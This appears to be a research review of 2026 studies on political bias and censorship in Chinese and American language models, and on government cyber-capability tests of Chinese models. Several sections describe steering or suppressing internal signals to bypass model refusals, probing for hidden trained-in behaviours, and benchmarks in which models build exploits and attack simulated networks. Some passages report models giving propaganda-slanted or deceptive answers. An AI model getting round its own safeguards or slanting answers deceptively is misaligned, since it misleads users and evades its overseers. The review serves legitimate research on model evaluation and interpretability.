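To separate the two effects, researchers need models from both countries and questions in both languages. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) covers all four combinations. Lim and Röttger asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, plots for novels and other texts about 60 political issues, using 36,000 prompts per model. Another model then rated each text on a scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical. The table shows the share of texts on China-related issues that were entirely favourable, averaged over the two models in each group.

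| Origin of the models | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3) | 6.5% | 19.4% | 12.9 points |
| Chinese (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-3) | 8.6% | 29.9% | 21.3 points |
| Origin effect | 2.1 points | 10.5 points | |

Each row compares the two languages for one group of models, and each column compares the two groups in one language. In English, the Chinese models were only slightly more favourable than the American ones. Both groups were much more favourable in Chinese, but the increase was 8.4 points larger for the Chinese models, so origin and language seem to reinforce each other.

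In the table, Chinese models questioned in Chinese differ by 23.4 points from American models questioned in English. Questioning the American models in Chinese removes more than half of that difference, so a comparison that ignored language could wrongly attribute all of it to the developers.

Across all 60 issues, Lim and Röttger found that language mattered slightly more than the developer's country. The developer's country tended to matter more on issues about the United States, while language mattered more on many issues about China.

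The same arithmetic gives a very different result for the Taiwan questions. Ko's six Chinese models passed 25% of them in Chinese and 17% in English, while the other eleven passed 77% and 83%. The two groups differ by more than 50 points in either language, while each group's pass rate differs by less than ten points between languages.

### Why the studies disagree

The tests disagree partly because they ask about different subjects. Chinese models tend to repeat Beijing's fixed position on Taiwan in any language. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports a test of four Chinese models with 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked about a country's policy on Taiwan, the models inserted China's official line in 71% of English answers and 95% of Mandarin ones. When asked how a country treats its political opposition, they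 did so in 23% of English answers and 65% of Mandarin ones. A test about Taiwan will therefore tend to show a smaller difference between languages than one about other countries' domestic politics.

How the answers are scored matters at least as much. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models deflected 23% of political questions in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, but only 2% in English. A count of refusals misses these answers. This may be why *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused almost the same share of prompts in English (2.5%) and Chinese (2.7%), although the subjects it refused most often differed between the two languages. In Lim and Röttger's test, the two Chinese models refused only 4.5% of the Chinese prompts about China, but wrote entirely favourable texts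 for 29.9%.

Refusals may also be becoming less common. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small open-weight models that can describe images. They scored refusals separately from answers that advance the government's account, such as calling the Tank Man photograph a military parade. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers advancing the government's account rose. Prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, and this effect appeared in every model, Chinese or not.

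The result can depend heavily on the model's release date. The non-profit SpeechMap put 50 sensitive questions to successive DeepSeek models in English, Chinese and Finnish, and China Media Project (2025) analysed the answers. In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, R1 of January 2025 to 30%, and R1-0528 of May 2025 to 2% (one question). In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the first R1. Pan and Xu may well have been right that language mattered less than origin for the models they tested, most of which dated from 2023, but their finding doesn't carry over to a model like R1-0528.

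The effect of language also varies among Chinese developers' models. In the CEIAS test, on the ten most sensitive topics, Zhipu's GLM-5 inserted official Chinese positions in 8% of English answers and 62% of Mandarin ones. For Kimi K2.5, the share rose from 41% to 83%. For Qwen 3.5, it stayed at about 14%, so testing only Qwen would have shown almost no effect of language.

Results also depend on how researchers access the model. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a Reporters Without Borders test of three Chinese chatbots, found nearly identical refusals and official-sounding answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The services' filters may have hidden differences between the models' own answers. But filters alone don't explain the language gap. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in an earlier CAISI test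 of downloaded DeepSeek models, without the company's filters, V3.1 agreed with misleading Party claims in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones. The figure for American models was 2 to 3%.

### What an English-only tester misses

A tester who asked R1-0528 about China only in English would have found a fairly open model and missed the answers it gives Chinese speakers, including those in Taiwan, Singapore or California. The model's answers in the two languages also differ on subjects other than China. When China Media Project asked it in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, it answered in detail. In Chinese, it replied that China doesn't comment on the domestic affairs of the United States.

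GLM 5.2 was willing to criticise China in *InfoOps Bench*, but that result was for English. Its predecessor, GLM-5, changed its behaviour between English and Mandarin more than any other model in the CEIAS test, so GLM 5.2 may not be as frank in Chinese.

Someone testing only in English would also miss how American models' answers change with the language. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A company that replaced DeepSeek with an American model to avoid Chinese official positions might therefore still get some of them in its Chinese-language service.

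Testing only in Chinese causes the opposite mistake. Kimi K2 Thinking's score of 26% is a poor guide to how the model would answer a Spanish company's customers in Spanish.

### What translation changes

Comparing languages requires questions that mean the same thing in both, and political vocabulary makes this difficult. Even Pan and Xu, who did their own translations, sometimes used quite different terms in the two languages. The left column gives a literal translation of their Chinese wording.

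| Chinese wording, literally | English wording |
|---|---|
| The June Fourth incident | The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre |
| China's three years of difficulty | The Great Chinese Famine |
| The 1959 disturbances in Tibetan areas | The 1959 Tibetan uprising |
| China's internet commentators | The 50 Cent Party |
| The Republic of China | Taiwan |

The Chinese terms are mostly the ones that people in China would use, so the questions sound natural. The English terms are often more critical, so the two versions differ in more than language. For example, "50 Cent Party" is a mocking name for people paid to post in support of the government. If harsher wording makes a model more likely to refuse, these questions would raise the refusal rate in English and make the language effect look smaller than it is. The English wording can also make a question easier to answer, since "protests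 and massacre" already describes what happened.

Machine translation is another problem, because the translator is usually a language model too. The CEIAS researcher translated the questions automatically. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, had Claude translate descriptions of international conflicts into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. If a model then sided with China more often, either the Chinese language or the Xinhua style might be responsible. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites earlier work finding that models' translations from Hebrew into English leaned left and their translations from English into Hebrew leaned right, though not for every model.

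Translating a model's answers can hide the wording a researcher is looking for. Pan and Xu used GPT-4o to translate English answers into Chinese so that they could apply the same refusal phrases and length limit to both. Human reviewers checked 5% of the translations and found all of those accurate. But if a researcher who reads no Chinese has a model's answers translated into English, and the translator turns "disturbances" into "uprising", the researcher won't learn that the model used the government's word.

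Translation also affects which questions count as sensitive. Pan and Xu put the famine among the 30 less sensitive questions, but they class the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it, as sensitive. Baidu can return plenty of pages about "three years of difficulty" because that is the official term, so the check on Baidu is weak evidence that a Chinese model will treat "the Great Chinese Famine" as equally harmless.

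Judgments of accuracy have the same weakness. To pass one of Ko's questions, a model had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan). An answer that called Taiwan's status disputed and explained both sides could fail. The French model Mistral Large 3 passed only four questions in Chinese and three in English, fewer than MiniMax M2, so a low score does not by itself show Chinese government influence. Readers cannot see these grading decisions in a single accuracy figure, so testers should publish their answer keys and have people who read both languages apply them.

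### What could cause the differences

Teams using different questions and scoring methods have found that many Chinese models repeat or protect Beijing's positions more in Chinese than in English, and that they usually do so more than American models asked in the same language. The evidence for this behaviour is solid, but the reasons for it are much less clear.

Training text probably accounts for some of the language effect. China's rules for chatbots don't govern OpenAI or Anthropic, so when their models give answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, the most likely reason is that they were trained on Chinese text shaped by censors and state media.

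For Chinese models, deliberate training would produce the same pattern. According to CEIAS, a company that wants approval for a public service in China must submit a test of 2,000 questions, and its model has to respond acceptably to at least 90% of them. The company has most reason to prepare the model for questions in Chinese, since its users and regulators write in Chinese. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a large difference between languages that the training text is responsible, or from a small one that the company acted deliberately.

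The origin effect is just as ambiguous, because Chinese developers differ from American ones in their training text as well as in the laws they follow. Pan and Xu noticed that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, refused far less than the others. Regulation could explain this difference, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and one model isn't enough evidence to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't establish a causal link.

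Bladon and Bent compared seven open-weight models before and after their developers turned them into assistants. They found that Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral between China and other countries beforehand, but strongly favoured China afterwards. Switching to Chinese made five of the seven finished models more favourable to China, too few to rule out chance. Qwen 2.5 was one of the two exceptions and favoured China more strongly in English.

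## Looking inside downloaded weights

Comparing a model's answers in two languages often doesn't show why it won't discuss something. A Chinese model that refuses a question about an obscure protest, such as the one in Pantu, may lack the facts, or it may have learned them and later been trained not to state them. Researchers need to distinguish these two cases to find out whether censorship affected what the model learned or only what it says.

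Outputs can sometimes show whether a model that refuses a question has the facts to answer it. A model that describes an event in English but refuses in Chinese evidently does. If a model refuses in every language, asking again won't help much, but researchers who have the weights can alter its internal activity and see whether the answer changes. They can also compare it with an earlier version, from before its developer turned it into an assistant.

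### Facts that the models leave out

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), provides some of the clearest evidence of withheld knowledge. The team generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive Chinese topics and selected 90 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered particularly badly. They then compiled more than 1,500 facts for those 90 questions that the American model GPT-4.1-mini stated repeatedly and a Google model confirmed.

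They then counted how many of the facts appeared in ten answers to each question. A smaller Qwen3 model's answers included 26% of the facts when it was asked normally, and 73% with the most effective of several methods for getting more honest answers. None of the methods supplied information about the sensitive topics, so the additional facts must already have been in the weights.

Failing to bring out the remaining 27% of the facts doesn't show that the model lacks them, since they may just be harder to elicit. The 26% is also a poor guide to normal use, because the team picked questions that a Qwen model did badly on.

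The most effective methods also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, though no method eliminated false answers. The Qwen3 models could identify their own false answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini could. But when Casademunt and colleagues searched a model's internal activity for hidden facts, they found little, because most of the patterns reflected words in the text. In this study, the weights were useful mainly because they let the researchers control how the model ran.

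### Recognising a political question

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 4,096 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Researchers can train a simple classifier on these lists to sort prompts into two groups. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a group based on the total. If the classifier sorts new prompts well, the numbers contain information about the difference between the groups.

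Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tried this on nine small open-weight models, eight Chinese and one from Microsoft. He used 24 questions on sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Covid, and 24 matching questions on other subjects. The classifier sorted all 48 correctly in every model, at every layer he tested.

A classifier could get that result even if the model had no built-in censorship detector, because with 4,096 weights it can fit practically any division of 48 prompts, including a meaningless one. In Qwen3-8B, classifiers trained on the 48 political and control prompts with the labels shuffled at random also got everything right. So did a classifier that separated food from technology, trained on only 16 prompts.

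A harder test is to train the classifier on five of the six sensitive subjects and see whether it recognises the sixth. Across eight models, average accuracy ranged from 94% to 100%, while a similar test with shuffled labels gave about 50%. These averages come from the best layer in each model, which Frank chose after seeing the results. Two of the models scored only about 80% in a range of middle layers fixed in advance. Even so, the models seem to represent something that these subjects have in common.

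A model can recognise a subject without censoring it. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99% on the harder test. The Chinese model Yi-1.5-9B also recognised political questions, but refused none of them in English and only 6% in Chinese. A model presumably also has to recognise a question's subject to answer it well. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests whether classifiers can tell truthful answers about China from deceptive ones, which is closer to detecting censorship. It leaves out refusals, and an AI judge decides which of the remaining answers are deceptive.

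### Suppressing the signal

Frank suppressed the political signal in four models to test whether it affects what they write. Human coders then read answers from three of them: GLM-4-9B, a small DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini. The table converts his percentages into numbers of answers.

| Type of answer | Normal (32 answers) | Signal suppressed (32 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 |
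| Evasive | 6 | 4 |
| Confused or made up | 5 | 4 |

With the censorship signal removed, Frank counted two more accurate answers and two fewer evasive ones. Chance could easily produce these differences, so they support a much weaker claim than his conclusion that these models answer correctly once the signal is gone.

The evidence on refusals is a little better. Frank reports that suppressing the political signal eliminated refusals in every model he checked, while suppressing unrelated signals, such as one for formality, did not. But most of the models rarely refused anyway. The DeepSeek model refused only two of 48 prompts, and Phi-4-mini refused three. In Qwen3-8B, which refused more, the result depended on how he defined the signal. Suppressing a signal derived from Tiananmen questions alone eliminated the refusals, while suppressing one derived from eight subjects lowered the refusal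 rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

Qwen3-8B also reacted very differently from the other three models. With the political signal suppressed, only one of its 96 answers was accurate. It named the wrong event in 39% of them, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Frank suggests that this model stores its facts together with its tendency to withhold them, so that removing one removes the other. The intervention may instead have damaged the model, since 19% of the answers were incoherent. Another team, discussed below, altered a different internal signal in Qwen3-8B and got a reasonable account of June 1989, so the facts and the tendency to withhold them can evidently be separated.

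Frank also asked whether political avoidance is just general caution. He compared the political signal with the one that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In four of five models, the similarity never exceeded 0.07, so the two seem to be separate. In GLM-4 it reached 0.93 with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set. For Yi, an early estimate from eight pairs of safety prompts was 0.83, which would have led to the opposite conclusion, but it fell to 0.06 when he used 120 pairs.

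In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) used 120 pairs of prompts to search for the individual components that turn recognition into refusal. Frank found candidates in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Disabling them weakened the activity of later components, but the answers often stayed the same. Phi-4-mini still refused 30 of 30 test prompts without its candidate component, and a broader intervention in Gemma changed one refusal out of 30. The follow-up is by the same author, so it isn't an independent replication.

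### Answers in English, refusals in Chinese

Frank also compared what the models wrote in the two languages. He used 32 English prompts, ranging from neutral to provocative, and 16 Chinese ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party propaganda). On comparable questions about Western history, such as the Kent State shootings, every model scored about 1.

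| Model | Refused, of 32 in English | Refused, of 16 in Chinese | Propaganda score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 0 | 3 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4 | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0 | 3 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5 (4B and 9B) | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

GLM-Z1 is the best example of withheld knowledge. It gave detailed answers to all 32 English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused Chinese prompts about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. A lack of facts can't explain those refusals. Another of Frank's tables gives four refusals in Chinese for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4, but this makes little difference.

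The other rows are harder to interpret, because all 16 Chinese prompts were accusatory or provocative, while half of the English ones were milder. Qwen3-8B refused four prompts in each language, which is 12.5% of the English prompts and 25% of the Chinese ones, so harsher wording could explain the whole increase. Microsoft's model refused as many Chinese prompts as the two GLM models, so a refusal in Chinese doesn't have to come from a Chinese developer's policy. Frank thinks Microsoft's model reacts to provocative wording and the Chinese models react to the subject. The Chinese prompts can't test this, because none of them was neutral.

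The propaganda scores are only a rough ranking. When Gemini sorted 96 other answers, it called 43 evasive, but a human reader agreed on only 14 of those. Two people reviewed 128 Chinese answers, 32 from each of four models. They found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from DeepSeek-R1, but in none from GLM-4, which was accurate 88% of the time. Each model's 32 answers appear to come from 16 prompts, each answered once normally and once with an unrelated signal suppressed, so they are weaker evidence than answers to 32 different prompts would be. The gap between GLM-4 and Qwen2.5-7B is too large for this to matter much. GLM-4 also differs sharply from GLM-Z1, although both come from Zhipu, so knowing who developed a model doesn't reliably predict how it will behave.

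### How a crosscoder compares two models

Frank decided in advance to look for a political signal, but a crosscoder can find differences between models that nobody has thought to look for. Researchers who use one assume that a model's internal activity is a mixture of recurring patterns, called features, which ideally correspond to recognisable ideas such as legal language or winter weather. The crosscoder learns a set of features that can be combined to approximate the activity of two models as they process the same text. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's activity may represent something specific to that model.

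In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used the method to compare models from different developers, pairing Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and a small DeepSeek model with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. For each pair, they recorded activity from the middle of both models at 100 million matching points in web pages and chat logs. The crosscoder learned 131,072 features and used about 200 of them at a time. In the Qwen–Llama comparison, these features accounted for 82% of the variation in the models' activity.

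An ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models reduces the crosscoder's error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other, which uncovered more differences in their tests. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared the two designs on a different task and found no significant advantage in keeping effects confined to one model (p = 0.12).

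The reserved lists still contain a lot of noise. In the comparison of Qwen and Llama, both lists included features for hacking, violence and sexual content, subjects hardly unique to either model. Features for hiking trails and leap years got the top score for exclusivity. Claude Opus 4.1 read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, described the feature, and flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as worth investigating. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening, followed by other tests.

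### The feature for Chinese government positions

For the most interesting features, they strengthened or weakened the feature while the model was writing.

| Model | Their name for the feature | Effect when strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CCP alignment | Defends Chinese government positions |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | CCP alignment | Defends Chinese government positions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Asserts that the United States is superior |
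| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Says that it is ChatGPT |

Qwen3-8B normally refused to explain the significance of 4 June 1989. Weakening the feature produced an answer describing the protests, their military suppression and civilian deaths, while strengthening it produced an answer stating that the government had aimed to maintain social stability. The list of features for Qwen also included narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

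To measure the feature's effect, the researchers asked the model 30 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects with the feature at 17 settings, from strongly weakened to strongly strengthened. Claude Opus 4.1 scored each answer for agreement with the Chinese government and for coherence. Agreement rose as they strengthened the feature and fell as they weakened it, while the answers stayed coherent. The same adjustment had almost no effect on Llama. A similar test with 30 questions about the United States confirmed the effect of Llama's feature, so an American model also has a national slant that researchers can strengthen.

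When Jiralerspong and Bricken weakened the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B, the model tried to write out the songs and books they requested, but mostly made up the words. It had learned to refuse to give information that it largely didn't have. So finding the mechanism behind a refusal doesn't prove that the model is withholding anything. Researchers also have to check whether the answers it gives after they weaken that mechanism are true.

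### What the name and the 30 questions leave open

Features don't come with names, so someone has to label them. Claude described Qwen's main feature as terms related to human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists in China. The researchers called it "CCP alignment", based on the effect of adjusting it. Claude's label describes a subject, while the researchers' label describes an attitude. The feature might mark a question as sensitive, and strengthening it might then trigger whatever response the model has learned for sensitive questions. In that case, it would be closer to the recognition signal that Frank studied than to a pro-government attitude, and the 30-question test would have the same result.

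The feature seems to be real. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained six crosscoders on Qwen and Llama and found a feature of this kind in all six, but an American exceptionalism feature in only four. The automatic descriptions varied considerably between runs, however. Some covered authoritarian governments in general, with North Korea, Cuba or Ethiopia alongside China, so calling all of these the same feature involves some judgment. When the researchers strengthened the feature in Qwen and asked about controversies in other countries, it began to generate text about the Communist Party, which suggests that the feature is at least specific to communist politics.

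The researchers chose the 30 questions themselves, and a single AI judge scored the answers on a scale that puts polite refusal halfway between frankness and propaganda. They checked some of Claude's ratings by hand, but on a different measure. The judge rated the accuracy of the answers about the United States but not of those about China. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence, because the scores moved steadily over many settings and Llama's didn't.

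Generalising from so few questions would still be risky. Frank's study includes a screening of dozens of models for whether they censor Chinese subjects more than comparable Western subjects. Kimi K2 showed a gap of 88 percentage points with eight questions and nine points with 32. Baidu's Ernie censored Chinese subjects 50 points less than Western ones with eight questions, but 74 points more with 32.

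The DeepSeek result adds less than it seems to. DeepSeek made this small model by training Alibaba's Qwen3 8B Base on reasoning text from its own much larger R1-0528, according to LM Studio's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*. The feature could therefore come from Alibaba's training, DeepSeek's text or both. Frank's small DeepSeek model also has a Qwen base. Neither study looked inside the large DeepSeek models that most people use.

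Larger models will be harder to study this way. Most leading Chinese models use a mixture of experts, whereas Qwen3-8B is dense. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that comparing the two designs still requires significant work. China's proposed export controls on model weights would also affect the largest models first.

### When in training the behaviour appeared

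Weights can reveal something about a model's history if the developer also publishes the base model, the version that has only learned to continue text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce the finished assistant's internal activity on harmless text. The trained model's activity also matched the assistant's on other subjects, but not on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with the base and assistant versions of Llama 2 showed no such exception.

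This nearly replicates the general finding independently and by a different method, though it does not replicate the specific feature. It also fits Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China only after Alibaba turned it into an assistant. Together, the two studies make it likely that much of this model's political behaviour comes from the later stage of training.

Casademunt and colleagues found that a version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on Llama produced falsehoods about sensitive Chinese topics much less often than the original R1. They suggest this may be because the Llama base is uncensored.

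None of this identifies the training data or the person who decided to use it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* calls Qwen's behaviour "deliberately installed", but concedes that its evidence supports something "narrower than a claim about intent". That concession is right, because Alibaba's staff could have written model answers to political questions to satisfy regulators, or trained the assistant on text from another Chinese model that already avoided the subject, and both could leave similar traces in the weights. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise make no claim about where their features came from. To find out, researchers would need Alibaba's training records or an account from someone who worked on the model.

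## American and British government tests of Chinese models

Testers can find out how well a model writes software or breaks into a network without seeing the developer's training records, by setting it tasks and counting its successes. Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, regularly test Chinese models this way. They often summarise the results as a lag, the number of months by which a Chinese model trails the best American ones. The House committees that want to restrict Chinese models have used this figure in their arguments. But testers have to infer the lag from these results, and its size depends a good deal on the method they use.

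### Nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check for mistakes in this setup, it repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got matching results.

The model was tested on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in five domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with results from the three mathematics competitions averaged.

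| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
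| Mathematics | Three competitions | 98 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, but much worse on hacking and on two non-public tests. The hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult puzzles, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of them. In PortBench, a non-public test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other non-public test, the ARC-AGI-2 set, is called "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen its tasks.

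### From test scores to months

To combine these results, CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If one student takes a hard exam and another an easy one, their marks aren't comparable. Item response theory solves this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and assumes that:

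probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. It used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks that DeepSeek V4 Pro was not tested on, and gave the five domains equal weight.

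The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(ability − difficulty). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI converts abilities to a points scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

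GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of 14 to 1 and succeed 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. In its DeepSeek report, CAISI describes the scale as 200 points for three times the odds, which is consistent with this calculation because 10^(200/400) is 3.16.

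The raw percentages give smaller ratios. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about five times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on the hacking puzzles and only 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified. Averages make models look more alike because every benchmark contains some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does. But the difference between the two ratios also shows that DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to GPT-5.5 at some kinds of work and far behind at others, which a single ability score doesn't show.

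CAISI then plotted each model's ability against its release date and fitted one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese line reaches a given level about eight months after the American line. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

At that pace, the American frontier gained roughly 57 points a month (460 points in eight months). CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. Random variation therefore hardly affects the estimated lag, and the choice of tests matters far more.

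### How much depends on the choice of tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. That is a lag of about two months, compared with eight on CAISI's benchmarks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't have kept only the unflattering ones, but they may still not be a fair sample of what people use models for.

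Developers can't train a model on non-public test tasks they have never seen, but nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench's tasks are sensible or its scoring is fair. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, but by only five on SWE-Bench Verified and one on GPQA-Diamond. Training on the public tests could explain this pattern, but so could PortBench being harder for all but the strongest models. The American GPT-5.4 mini has a similar gap between its software scores, with 73 on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, compared with 74 and 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

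CAISI's cost comparison is easier to dispute. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. The comparison is reasonable for a customer looking for the best cheap model, but it can't show how much cheaper DeepSeek is than the expensive American models it excluded.

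UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had done about as well on its hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, based on the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek was therefore about 45 times cheaper in this test, while in CAISI's it cost about the same as its American competitor. The two results can both be correct because the tests made different comparisons.

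CAISI also answers to political leadership in the Department of Commerce. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the evaluation made clear "that American AI dominates". It ranked DeepSeek behind American models on both cost and performance. But the 2026 report found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on most tests, which suggests that CAISI's staff also publish results less convenient for the Secretary.

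Stanford University's AI Index reports a gap that sounds much smaller, with the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7% on a public leaderboard. On leaderboards of this kind, people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. The ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage even though no model had changed. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which on the usual scale means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

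A lead of that size is compatible with an eight-month lag, because most people ask chatbots for things that many models do well, and their votes partly reflect style. CAISI's tests include problems that most models fail. The votes are more useful for choosing a model to draft emails, while CAISI's figure is better for judging whether a model can carry out long technical work.

### Kimi K3, before the weights came out

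Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model without waiting for the weights and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They tested only hacking abilities, and ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. They don't say who hosted it.

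In ExploitBench, the model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table includes the ExploitBench averages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

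| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached is more informative. The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network, setting off alarms has no consequences, and the designers ensured there is a way through.

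UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards around the American models but left Kimi K3's on. This could have lowered Kimi K3's scores, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain why the scores were low. The comparison also overstates what the public could do with the American models, because the versions on sale have safeguards.

The overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is much less certain than the scores for the other models. The institutes based it only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern one piece of software. They could still estimate Kimi K3's ability because item response theory accounts for task difficulty, but it can't show how well the model does at kinds of hacking it wasn't tested on.

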